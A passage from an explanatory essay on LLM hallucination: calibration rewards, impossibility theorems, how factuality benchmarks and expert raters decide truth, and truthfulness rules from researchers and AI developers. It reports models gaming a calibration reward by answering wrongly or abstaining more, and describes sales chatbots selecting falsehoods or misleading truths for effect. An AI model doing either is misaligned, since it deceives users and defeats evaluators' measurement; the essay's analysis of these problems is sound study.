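where $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is 70 per cent likely to be correct, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns only 0.40.

Without the first term in this reward, leaving the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found similar behavior in experiments that counted abstentions as wrong answers. Under some rewards, models abstained more as their accuracy fell, apparently because a predictably wrong answer received a higher reward than an honest attempt.

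### Incentives or architecture

*Incentives or Ontology?* attributes the errors to the transformer, the type of network that most language models use, rather than to scoring. A transformer learns which words occur together and, where its training text is sparse, fills the gaps with plausible text. The paper cites its two authors' earlier experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. The two authors report that the program prevented all false answers.

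The objection is right that a scoring rule cannot supply a missing birthday, and some errors depend on how a model represents text. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such failures to a poor model, and a system that receives tokens instead of letters is poorly suited to counting letters.

But the Oracle's success is weak evidence against incentives as the cause. A program that has the right answers can block wrong ones whatever caused them, and its success doesn't show that nothing else would work. *Incentives or Ontology?* also concedes that a model can learn abstention as a pattern of text, but denies that it can tell when to abstain. The experiment with two answers suggests otherwise, since the models reduced their errors by checking their own answers, without any store of facts.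 They need only a signal that correlates with error, such as inconsistency, not a concept of truth. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing scores better than abstaining on most tests, which makes incentives a likely reason why hallucinations persist, but they don't show how much each cause contributes.

### A theorem about factual speakers

*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, EMNLP 2023) starts from a correspondence theory of truth, in which each sentence $\ell$ refers to exactly one state of the world, $R(\ell)$. A function $V_0$ assigns 1 to states that hold and 0 to the others, so a sentence is true if $V_0[R(\ell)] = 1$. A factual speaker has correct evidence about the world, knows which sentences describe which states, and knows which sentences mean the same thing. A language model is factual if everything it outputs is true, and faithful if its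 output agrees with its evidence, even if that evidence is wrong.

The main premise is that a language model learns only from strings of words and never observes $V_0$. If a model outputs "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in a world where this is true, it would produce the same output in a possible world where the training text is the same but the sentence is false. Nothing in its training therefore guarantees that the output is true. A second theorem extends this result to training text that contains only true sentences, because a model can combine them into a new sentence that is false.

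Bouyamourn says the result means that language models can always hallucinate, not that they always do. The same reasoning applies to a person using an atlas, since the same atlas could exist in a world where it was wrong. In the actual world, documents name Canberra as Australia's capital largely because it is the capital, so the text is good evidence, though not a guarantee. The theorem therefore rules out certainty but doesn't establish how accurate a model can be.

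Bouyamourn's remedy is to print an output only if it paraphrases a sentence in a verified collection, and otherwise to print "I don't know". This makes the system faithful, and also factual if the collection is correct. The requirement is strict because it can exclude true conclusions drawn by combining sentences. For example, "Canberra is the capital" and "Parliament sits in the capital" together imply that parliament sits in Canberra, but that conclusion paraphrases neither sentence. Bouyamourn also acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about what counts as evidence in some fields, and that treating one collection as ground truth is risky.

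### Arguments from Gödel and Tarski

Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, applies to any formal theory that is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. Every such theory has a sentence that it neither proves nor disproves. Rosser put all possible proofs in a numbered list and constructed a sentence that amounts to "For every proof of this sentence there is an earlier proof of its negation". If the theory proved this sentence, it could also prove that none of the finitely many earlier proofs is a proof of the negation, which would disprove the sentence. If the theory disproved the sentence, it could also prove that no proof of the sentence comes earlier, which would prove the sentence. Either way, the theory would be inconsistent.

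A language model's outputs don't meet these conditions:

- They are not consistent. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for one person.
- They have no fixed formal language. English words change their reference with the context, and new words appear.
- They are not closed under deduction. A model may accept two premises and reject what follows from them, as the tests of reworded questions found.

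Even where the conditions hold, incompleteness is not error. An incomplete theory leaves some sentences undecided, which is like a model answering "I don't know" rather than giving a false answer.

Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, explicitly assumes that a system's reasoning component is a theory of the required kind. Each version of the system then leaves some sentence undecided, however far developers extend it. By Löb's theorem, such a theory can prove "If S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it already proves, so it cannot prove that all its own reasoning is sound. Majumdar does not show that any language model meets these conditions. A system that outputs only theorems checked in Lean comes close to meeting them, but the same limit applies to every mathematician who uses the same axioms.

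Tarski's undefinability theorem supports a stronger argument, which does not require the model to be consistent or to make deductions. Suppose that a language model ran as a fixed program, accepted sentences of any length, and answered "true" or "false" to every sentence of arithmetic. If it were always right, "the model answers 'true' to sentence number $x$" would be a computable property that held for exactly the true sentences. Arithmetic can define every computable property, so it could define its own truth, which Tarski proved impossible. The model must therefore be wrong about some sentence. The proof does not apply to a model that can abstain or that has a maximum input length, and it gives no reason to expect mistakes about capitals or ulcers.

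Other uses of Gödel are much weaker. Karpowicz describes a 2024 argument by Banerjee and colleagues that a language model cannot verify its answers because its training set is incomplete. But Gödel's theorem is about formal theories that leave some sentence undecided, not training sets that lack some facts. *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, a draft by Buono (2026), claims a limit that covers AI systems, legal systems and economic models, but Gödel's theorem does not apply to statutes, because they are not a consistent formal theory of arithmetic. The draft also assumes that a program can always decide whether a sentence is derivable by listing all the derivations. Such a search may never end, as with satisfiability in first-order logic. Some formal theories can also describe their own limits, contrary to Buono's claim. Standard arithmetic, for example, can prove that if it is consistent, it cannot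 prove its own Gödel sentence.

### The ground truth that the proofs assume

Each of these proofs assumes a standard of truth and gives no way to tell which statements meet it. Xu and colleagues start with $f$, Kalai and colleagues with $V$, and Bouyamourn with $V_0$, while the arguments from Tarski rely on the intended interpretation of arithmetic. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* states that the diagonal argument presumes a ground truth defined outside the language models. Kalai and colleagues use an abstract set of errors to avoid disputes about what counts as an error.

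The inequality holds for any division of the statements into $V$ and $E$, provided that the training text contains only those labelled valid. Someone in 1970 could have put "Stress is the main cause of stomach ulcers" in $V$ and its denial in $E$, and the same proof would have given a lower limit on how often a language model departs from the medical opinion of 1970. Anyone applying the result to "France is hexagonal" or to a claim about the minimum wage must first decide which set the statement belongs in.

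## How factuality benchmarks decide what is true

A factuality benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking a language model's answers. Benchmark designers have to decide which statements count as true, and they have used several definitions of a fact.

### Five definitions of a fact

Most of these definitions date from 2021 to 2024, when language models were much weaker, but current benchmarks still use them.

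TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, requires literal truth about the real world, backed by reliable public evidence. A claim that holds only within a belief system, such as astrology, counts as false. Many of its 817 questions invite a popular misconception, for example by asking what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer because it states nothing false.

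FActScore (2023), by Sewon Min and colleagues, measures the share of claims in a text that a named source supports. A language model writes biographies, and a program splits each one into short statements and checks them against Wikipedia. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) uses a similar measure and assumes for this purpose that one document, such as a person's Wikipedia page, contains everything relevant about its subject, so a true claim that the document leaves out counts as an error.

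SAFE (2024), by Jerry Wei and colleagues, checks claims against Google search results instead of a single source. A language model splits a long answer into claims, rewrites vague ones so that they make sense alone, and drops irrelevant ones. It then searches for each remaining claim and judges whether the results support it.

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) avoids most disputes by including only questions meant to have one short, indisputable answer. A grader then only has to compare a reply with the stored answer. Some stored answers were still wrong, and in 2025 Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions.

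Other benchmarks rely on expert judgment. For ExpertQA (2024), specialists wrote questions in their own fields and rated each sentence of a model's answer on a five-point scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect". In NewsBench (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), people with fact-checking experience judge claims from models' answers about politics and current events.

Suppose that a language model states without qualification that raising the minimum wage does not reduce employment. The five definitions would probably lead to these verdicts:

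| Definition of a fact | What a grader would probably find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Literal truth backed by public evidence | Serious studies on both sides | Not true |
| Support by a named source | An encyclopedia article that describes the dispute | Unsupported |
| Support by web search | A 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, which found no loss of jobs in New Jersey's fast-food restaurants | Supported |
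| One undisputed answer | No such answer | Question left out |
| Expert judgment, under the NewsBench rule | No clear evidence against the claim | True |

The third verdict depends on luck, because a search could just as easily return a study that found job losses.

### Unsettled claims

The last verdict in the table follows from how NewsBench treats doubtful claims. Wilde and colleagues had experts mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it. The experts mark all other claims true, including ambiguous ones and those on which informed people disagree. Tests of support instead count a claim as unsupported unless the grader finds evidence for it. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, and 16 have good evidence, one is plainly false and three are unsettled. It scores 95 per cent under the NewsBench rule and 80 per cent under a test of support.

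The NewsBench rule can mark both a claim and its denial true. If one model states that raising the minimum wage reduces employment and another states that it doesn't, both get full credit because the evidence doesn't clearly contradict either claim. So when the evidence is unsettled, the rule tests whether a claim is defensible rather than true.

A test of support can mark both claims unsupported without contradiction, since "unsupported" doesn't mean "false". But the score treats unsupported claims the same as false ones. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measured how often this penalizes good claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims that VeriScore, an automatic checker that uses web search, had already judged. Where the two agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65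 per cent of those it rejected. A low score on such a test may therefore be partly due to failed searches.

A third label, such as "inconclusive", would avoid both problems if the final score counted it separately, but benchmarks often merge it with "false" to get a single percentage. A language model can also avoid the difficulty by reporting that economists disagree about the minimum wage, a claim that public evidence, a good encyclopedia and most economists would support.

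### Current benchmarks and scores

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), from Google, combines four tests:

- Memory: short questions, answered without tools, each with one undisputed answer that Wikipedia confirms.
- Search: harder questions with stored answers, for which the model can use a search engine.
- Document: long answers that must rely only on a supplied text.
- Images: answers about a picture, which must include the essential facts on a list that people wrote and must not contradict the list, the picture or common knowledge.

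The scores below, in per cent, date from December 2025, and developers have since released stronger models.

| Model | Overall | Memory | Search | Document | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |

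The overall score averages the four tests, although they define a fact differently. In the document test, for example, an answer that repeats an error in the supplied text counts as correct. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at search but worse at keeping to a document, so which model is better depends on the task.

The memory test contains almost no unsettled claims. Three people checked each proposed answer and could rate it "Inaccurate" if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if the topic was disputed. They then corrected the question or answer if they could, and otherwise dropped the question. Leaving out unsettled claims makes marking easier, but it means the test doesn't measure how a model handles a question like the one about the minimum wage.

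Google's models also helped to build and mark the tests. For the memory test, Gemini 2.5 Pro used search to draft the answers and later graded every model's replies. Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel of Gemini, OpenAI and xAI models. Both ranked the models in the same order, which is some reassurance about the grading. The choice of questions may have helped or hurt Gemini. The memory test kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed, and the search test dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory.

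People can make mistakes in the ground truth as well. In one published example from the image test, a model identifies a Mexican locomotive as an EMD FT built in 1945. The grader marks this as a contradiction because the list of facts gives 1949 as the year the locomotive was introduced. But the manufacturer stopped making the FT in 1945, so if the model identified the type correctly, the list is probably wrong or refers to a different event.

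NewsBench offers more recent scores, from May 2026. Wilde and colleagues gave four models 3,135 prompts and access to web search, and had an AI judge check every verifiable claim:

| Model | Answers with no false claim | Claims per answer | Share of claims judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
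| Grok 4.3 | 57.1% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

The models look further apart in the first column than in the last. A model that makes about 17 claims per answer can get something wrong in two answers out of five with an error rate of only a few per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher error rate than Grok 4.3 but more answers with no false claim, partly because its answers contained fewer claims.

The judge combined GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 helped grade its own answers. It may have been the most accurate of the four, but a judge from another developer would make the result more convincing. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) mention this risk of circularity in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, where it arises when the judge and the tested model have similar biases. They test judges by adding errors to correct answers in four steps. In one example, the first step changes the date of the Declaration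 of Independence from July to August 1776, and by the last step the answer has the colonies escaping Spanish rather than British rule. A good judge should lower the score at each step. Programs that split an answer into claims and checked each one did this better than language models that gave an overall verdict.

Amatya and colleagues found that changing a factuality test affected results more than training a model to be more factual. They retrained a small model with five published methods for improving factuality, and none produced a substantial gain. When they checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers, and the ranking changed. Using a different language model as the judge changed up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA.

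The formula for the score matters too. If an answer contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its precision is $S/T$. A one-line answer can easily have perfect precision, so VeriScore also measures recall, $\min(1, S/K)$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full marks. The final score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With $K = 20$, a biography with 12 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. An answer with a single supported claim has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, so it scores about 0.10. Researchers usually set $K$ to the typical number of claims that the models in the comparison make, so adding a model that makes more claims can lower the other models' scores. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models moved scores by more than 0.1, although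 the answers were identical.

### How far experts agree

Expert judgment would be a simpler standard if experts gave the same verdicts. Wilde and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the observed rate of disagreement, and $D_e$ is the rate expected if the raters assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually do. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose two experts each call 80 per cent of claims true. By chance they would disagree on $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32$ per cent of claims. If they actually disagree on 19.5 per cent, alpha is $1 - 0.195/0.32$, or about 0.39.

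When their experts judged the truth of claims, Wilde and colleagues found agreement of 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Experts with this score may still agree on about four claims in five, but they would agree on many of those by chance because most claims are true. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends relying on labels only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

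The experts' written reasons showed that they differed mainly over how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Because "most" is vague, experts who agree about what governments have said can still disagree about whether the claim is true. A senior fact-checker settled such cases, so every claim has a definite label, but the labels for disputed claims depend on one person's threshold.

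The experts agreed much more on whether an answer was politically neutral, with an alpha of 0.72, and for that task they followed a detailed flowchart. This suggests that agreement depends heavily on how precise the instructions are. A more precise rule for "most" would probably raise agreement about claims too, although people could agree perfectly while applying a bad rule.

The AI judge was stricter than the experts. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60 per cent of these, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The experts had therefore mislabelled some claims, but the 60 per cent also includes ambiguous ones, so it doesn't show how many.

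Meteorologists disagreed even more in a similar exercise. For *Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), three meteorologists compared 100 claims from weather reports with a second report on the same weather and marked each claim as supported, refuted or neutral. Each pair gave the same label to between 46 and 57 claims. Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha, was between 0.21 and 0.31. In each pair, one answered "supported" and the other "refuted" on only 10 to 14 claims. Most disagreements were about whether a claim was close enough to the other report to count as supported or refuted.

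Yu and colleagues gave the same instructions to language models. Their main AI judge matched the three meteorologists on 37, 57 and 63 claims, so on average it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This is a weak result, since agreement with the first meteorologist was barely better than chance. The AI judges also differed in strictness. With "supported" scored as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "refuted" as −1, the harshest judge averaged 0.05 and the most lenient 0.57 on the same claims.

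The weather study also shows that an expert reference can differ from the truth. The judge compared the model's report with a forecast from the US National Weather Service, but the model could read data on the weather that followed. Where the forecast was wrong, the model could lose marks for describing the weather correctly.

### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

The news experts and meteorologists disagreed with one another, but their disagreement doesn't show who was right. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured specialists' accuracy directly by hiding claims with known answers among those they had to check.

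The claims came from deep research reports, which AI agents write by searching for and combining many sources. The specialists were PhD students who had published in the relevant field, such as public health or control theory. Each proposed six research questions, received reports on them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. They knew that the task included hidden tests and that they had to pass them to be paid in full.

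A sentence counted as supported if sources backed every factual part of it and no equally credible source contradicted any part. Otherwise it counted as contradictory or inconclusive. The researchers mostly selected claims that were central to a report or that an AI checker had flagged as doubtful. Checking one claim could take hours.

The researchers made most of the hidden claims by adding an error to a real sentence. One report stated that soil contains about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells, and they changed this to one per 300. In another, they swapped the findings of two papers. In a third, they changed a trait from "among the factors" affecting students' listening scores to the "primary factor". The remaining hidden claims were true and had narrow, easily checked sources. After the specialists learned how the researchers had made the hidden claims, they confirmed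 99.3 per cent of the answers.

Working alone, the specialists were right about 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims. Rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 84 per cent, because 120 of the 143 in the final test set were planted errors. The researchers had planned four unsupported claims for every supported one. Only 27 per cent of the other claims in the test set were unsupported, so a specialist who expected the hidden claims to be similar would have accepted too many.

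An accuracy of 60.8 per cent means the specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly. They caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors (53 to 73 per cent), depending on how many of the 23 true claims they recognised. This is a poor result for people working in their own fields, and it suggests that labels from a single specialist will miss many subtle errors. The 39 per cent error rate may not apply to ordinary claims, because most of the claims tested were planted errors.

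The specialists then reviewed the same claims three more times. Each time, they saw an AI checker's verdicts and reasons and decided whether to change their own labels. They knew that either they or the checker could be wrong, but not how good the checker was.

| Stage | Correct on hidden claims |
|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 60.8% |
| After auditing SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
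| After auditing DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, running on GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| After auditing DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5 | 90.9% |

In the first audit, the specialists got 56 of the hidden claims wrong. The AI checker was right about 40 of these, and the specialists changed their minds on 32 of those 40. The checker was wrong about 23 claims that the specialists had got right, but it misled them on only 4, so they were clearly judging its arguments and not just deferring to it. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the checker had got wrong.

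No comparison group rechecked the claims without an AI checker, so some of the gain could have come from the extra time. The 16 uncorrected claims suggest that a second look alone achieved little, but they may also have been the hardest claims.

Huang and colleagues also compared DeepFact-Eval with the labels in older benchmarks. They took 200 sentences from ExpertQA that the original experts had called definitely correct or definitely incorrect, and DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 90 of the labels. The researchers set aside 14 of these, such as advice to ask a narrower question, because they were not factual claims. They gave 30 of the remaining 76 to new experts, who saw neither the original label nor DeepFact-Eval's verdict. The new experts reached the same verdict as DeepFact-Eval on 28 of the 30.

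This is strong evidence that many of the disputed labels were wrong. For example, one sentence defined an in-memory database as one that never saves data to disk. Its original label was "correct", but many in-memory databases do save data to disk. But the new experts could use AI tools, which may have biased them towards the checker's answers. Nobody rechecked the 110 sentences on which the checker and the original experts had agreed, so any errors they shared would have gone unnoticed.

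The checker did less well on SciFact, a benchmark that supplies a scientific abstract as evidence for each label. It disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 cases the abstract did not justify the label. For example, one abstract reported no convincing link between common variants of the gene CHEK2 and breast cancer. The label implied that the gene has no link to the disease at all, although a rare variant raises the risk. In the other 17 cases, experts compared the evidence for each side without knowing which side was the checker's. They favoured the original label six times and the checker four times, and could not decide on the other seven.

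### Fixed and revisable labels

These errors distort scores on benchmarks with fixed labels. If 10 of 100 labels are wrong, a language model that answers every question correctly scores 90, while one that repeats all 10 mistakes and gets the rest right scores 100. As models improve, wrong labels account for a growing share of their apparent errors, and the benchmark begins to reward models for matching those labels.

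Huang and colleagues let the labels in their benchmark change. When an AI checker disagrees with a label, it submits its evidence, and an auditor compares this with the reasons already on record. If the new evidence is better, the label changes. The checker is then scored against the revised labels. The benchmark can also be updated for new discoveries, such as the finding that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers.

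Auditing the labels that a checker disputes is circular, because the checker influences the labels it is scored against. Suppose a checker disagrees with 20 of 100 labels and so scores 80. If the auditors accept 12 of its objections, its score rises to 92, whether or not those objections were right. A competing checker that agreed with the old labels on all 12 claims loses 12 points. The audit can raise the score of the checker that submits the objections but can never lower it, so a persuasive checker has an advantage over one that is merely accurate.

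DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-4.1 agreed with 83.4 per cent of the final labels, compared with 69.1 per cent for the best competing system, but two versions of DeepFact-Eval had helped to revise those labels. The hidden claims provide a fairer comparison because their answers come from how the researchers made them, not from an audit. No competing system beat DeepFact-Eval on these claims either, so its lead is probably real, though the exact size is uncertain.

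Huang and colleagues plan to use AI auditors for most future revisions, with several safeguards:

- They will keep testing accuracy on hidden claims.
- They will publish each version of the labels with a list of changes, so that people can compare models on the same version.
- Human experts will check the labels again once revisions affect more than 5 per cent of them, or about 31 of the 621 test claims.

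These measures should catch many bad revisions, but hidden claims with planted errors may not resemble the mistakes AI systems naturally make. Human auditors offer limited protection against errors they share with the checker, as the 16 uncorrected claims show. Even perfect auditors could only compare published evidence, so a revised label records what is reasonable to believe at that time, which may still be false.

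Fixed labels are still better for questions whose answers are very unlikely to change with new evidence, such as whether 17 is prime or what the capital of Australia was in 2020. For harder claims, revisable labels are worth the risk if the auditors don't know which argument came from an AI system and the AI systems that propose changes come from different developers than the models under test. Some benchmarks could also use answers that neither experts nor AI systems wrote. For example, weather forecasts could be checked against later instrument readings.

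## Rules on truthfulness written by developers and governments

Benchmarks measure how often a language model gets facts right, but a bad score has no consequences unless someone makes a rule. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed a detailed one in *Truthful AI*. They worried more about systems that choose statements for their effect than about ordinary mistakes. A chatbot trained to sell may learn to say whatever leads to a sale, and it can tell a different falsehood to each of a million customers. Evans and colleagues call such a falsehood a lie even if the system intends nothing, as long as the falsehood was selected to benefit the speaker with little regard for truth.

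They define three properties of a system, where $\forall S$ means "for every statement $S$" and the arrow means "implies":

- Truthful: $\forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$
- Honest: $\forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$
- Undeluded: $\forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$

A system is honest if it states only what it believes, undeluded if it believes only what is true, and truthful if it states only what is true. These definitions need only Tarski's T-sentences for "true". A system that believed in 1970 that stress was the main cause of ulcers, and told patients so, would have been honest but neither truthful nor undeluded. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but a truthful system need not be honest, since it could state a truth it doesn't believe. A system that says and believes nothing has all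 three properties, so developers also have to aim for usefulness.

Evans and colleagues prefer a rule about truth to a rule about honesty. To enforce honesty, an evaluator would have to find out what a system believes, which current lie detectors can't do reliably. A system can also follow an honesty rule while saying false things, as long as it believes them. For example, training that rewards sales and punishes insincerity could lead a system to believe that the product it sells is excellent, whether or not it is.

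### Negligent falsehoods

Evaluators don't know every truth, so Evans and colleagues weaken the rule. It covers statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, not only those known to be false, but it applies only where an AI system could feasibly have recognised the problem. A statement that meets both conditions is a negligent falsehood, whatever the system's reason for making it.

The negligence standard is closer to reasonableness than to truth. Under it, a false statement isn't negligent if all the information available at the time supported it, and a true one may count as negligent if the evidence known to the evaluators suggests it is false.

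As with negligence in law, someone has to decide how much care to expect. Evaluators could put other AI systems in the same position and compare their answers. Suppose a chatbot that sells hats claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have given a more accurate answer or said "I don't know". Evaluators should ignore how capable the hat seller's system is, or companies would gain by deploying weak ones. The comparison fails if every company in a market has the same incentive to deploy a system that exaggerates. Evaluators might then have to build their own system.

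Alternatively, evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems could each give a statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1. The statement would be negligent if both scores fell below a threshold. An ambiguous statement would be scored by averaging over its possible meanings. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height but not if it refers to volume, so it would score about 0.9 if nine in ten readers think of height.

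To rate a whole system, evaluators could add up $(1 - \text{accuracy})^a$ over its statements, where a larger $a$ gives relatively more weight to severe falsehoods. With $a = 1$, ten half-truths, each with an accuracy of 0.5, add up to 5, and one lie with an accuracy of 0 adds 1. With $a = 4$, the ten half-truths add up to 0.625, and the lie still adds 1.

### Disputed questions

Evaluators cannot agree on the answers to some questions, even on a rough probability. Evans and colleagues use the minimum wage as an example. They would treat "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" as negligent because it is overconfident. But they would let a system say that minimum wage laws don't seem to reduce employment substantially in most places, provided it added that many people disagree with this reading of the evidence. An unqualified claim that a high minimum wage does reduce employment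 would also be overconfident. The NewsBench rule would accept both unqualified claims.

Evans and colleagues allow a system to make even claims that nearly everyone rejects, provided it adds the right caveats. For example, it may say that the Earth seems flat to it if it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. They want to leave room for dissent because a consensus can be mistaken. They mainly count a question as settled if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of those who investigate it thoroughly. In practice, a system may take either side of a question, but how confident it may sound depends on something like expert consensus.

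A probability isn't always a sufficient caveat. If a system claims to have considered all the evidence and found that God is exactly 72 per cent likely to exist, it discourages listeners from looking further. Evaluators could call the claim negligent whether they thought the figure too high or too low.

### Being true and being judged true

Evaluators can penalise only what they judge to be false, so developers have a reason to build systems that evaluators find credible, which may not be the most accurate ones. In 1970, a system that had found good evidence for a bacterial cause of ulcers would have risked a penalty if it had said so outright instead of repeating the textbooks. The pressure to repeat a falsehood is greater when most people want to believe it, because few companies or standards bodies would publicly defend an unwelcome truth.

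A system can also mislead people without saying anything false. A chatbot selling a car that has been in a crash can mention only that its last owner was a retired driving instructor. If a rule stops the chatbot from lying, training may push it towards more such remarks, and buyers may be easier to fool because they trust a system that meets the standard. Caveats can mislead too. If a normally very well-informed system says it has no idea whether a vaccine is safe, people will take its doubt as a bad sign. This counts against Evans and colleagues' claim that sounding less confident always makes a statement less likely to be judged negligent.

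The proposal by Evans and colleagues answers part of the objection. Evaluators would treat many rulings as provisional, keep re-examining them, publish their reasons in at least some cases and, where feasible, cancel a penalty if the statement turned out to be true. Developers could present evidence for their system's claims. The rule on caveats also helps, since the system in 1970 could have said that a bacterium seemed to cause ulcers but that nearly every doctor disagreed. It would have sounded less sure than its evidence justified, but researchers would have heard the claim. For misleading truths, Evans and colleagues suggest follow-up questions such as "Would a trusted third-party judge your statement to be misleading?" A false answer to that question could itself be negligent, though a car buyer would have to think to ask it.

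The objection applies to the alternatives too. Without a standard, developers still train language models to satisfy somebody, often raters or customers, who may check much less than a good evaluator would. Courts and scientific journals also reward credibility, but they remain useful because new evidence can change their decisions. The objection is therefore a reason to make rulings easy to overturn, and is most serious where the evaluators have a stake in the answer. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that political interests could capture the process and use it for censorship or propaganda.

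### When a system knows more than its evaluators

Evans and colleagues also require evaluators to understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they judge. Otherwise, evaluators must either penalise claims they cannot check, which denies users the benefit of the system's knowledge, or accept them, which lets the system lie freely. In 2021 this was not yet a problem, because a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions. Evans and colleagues expected experts to lose this advantage in some subjects before others.

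In late 2026 the condition still holds for many everyday questions that anyone can look up, such as those about capitals or official statistics. It no longer holds reliably for a specialist working alone on a technical report. In the *DeepFact* experiment, specialists did much better after auditing AI checkers than they did alone.

In mathematics the condition is stricter than necessary, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean without understanding the subject. The condition is also too strict wherever checking an answer is much easier than finding it. It matters most for claims that can't be checked this way, such as a new explanation of why employment fell in a particular town.

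When evaluators know less than the system they are evaluating, Evans and colleagues suggest verifying that its developers used training methods that produce truthful systems, or having trusted AI systems judge untrusted ones. Either way, someone must first establish that the method or the judge deserves trust. Language models also tend to share errors, so an AI judge may miss the falsehoods it has in common with the system it judges.

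### What developers tell their language models

AI companies write many of the rules that shape their chatbots' answers. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its language models to behave. xAI publishes system prompts for Grok, which are standing instructions the model receives before a user's message.

Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, a model should base its answers on evidence and reliable sources. On disputed questions, it should describe the significant views fairly, with more detail on those with more support, and should not give undue weight to minority views that lack factual backing. It must not steer users towards an agenda, and OpenAI says that refusing to engage with controversial topics can be a form of steering. OpenAI also ranks a confident right answer as the best outcome, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a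 hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, a model that is unsure may do better to abstain, but developers can apply the ranking in training only if they know which answers are right.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution puts more emphasis on honesty. Claude should not lie, even to spare someone's feelings, and should be open about how confident it is. It should follow the evidence and examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones. Anthropic asks for balance mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as it is for the shape of the Earth, Claude should generally say so plainly. Anthropic adds that seeking the truth can take courage, for example to disagree with experts. A model that sincerely believed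 a falsehood could state it and still comply with the honesty rule. Evans and colleagues described this loophole, which the demand to follow the evidence narrows.

xAI began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025. An early version told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July 2025, the instructions told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. They also told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if these were well substantiated. xAI removed that line from the version used on X within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages there. The company blamed a different set of outdated instructions, so the line may not have caused the posts. In any case, it left open what counts as substantiation.

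| Developer | What counts as evidence | Disputed questions | Disagreeing with official or expert bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Reliable sources, including established institutions | Describe the main views in proportion to their support | No ban, but minority views need factual backing |
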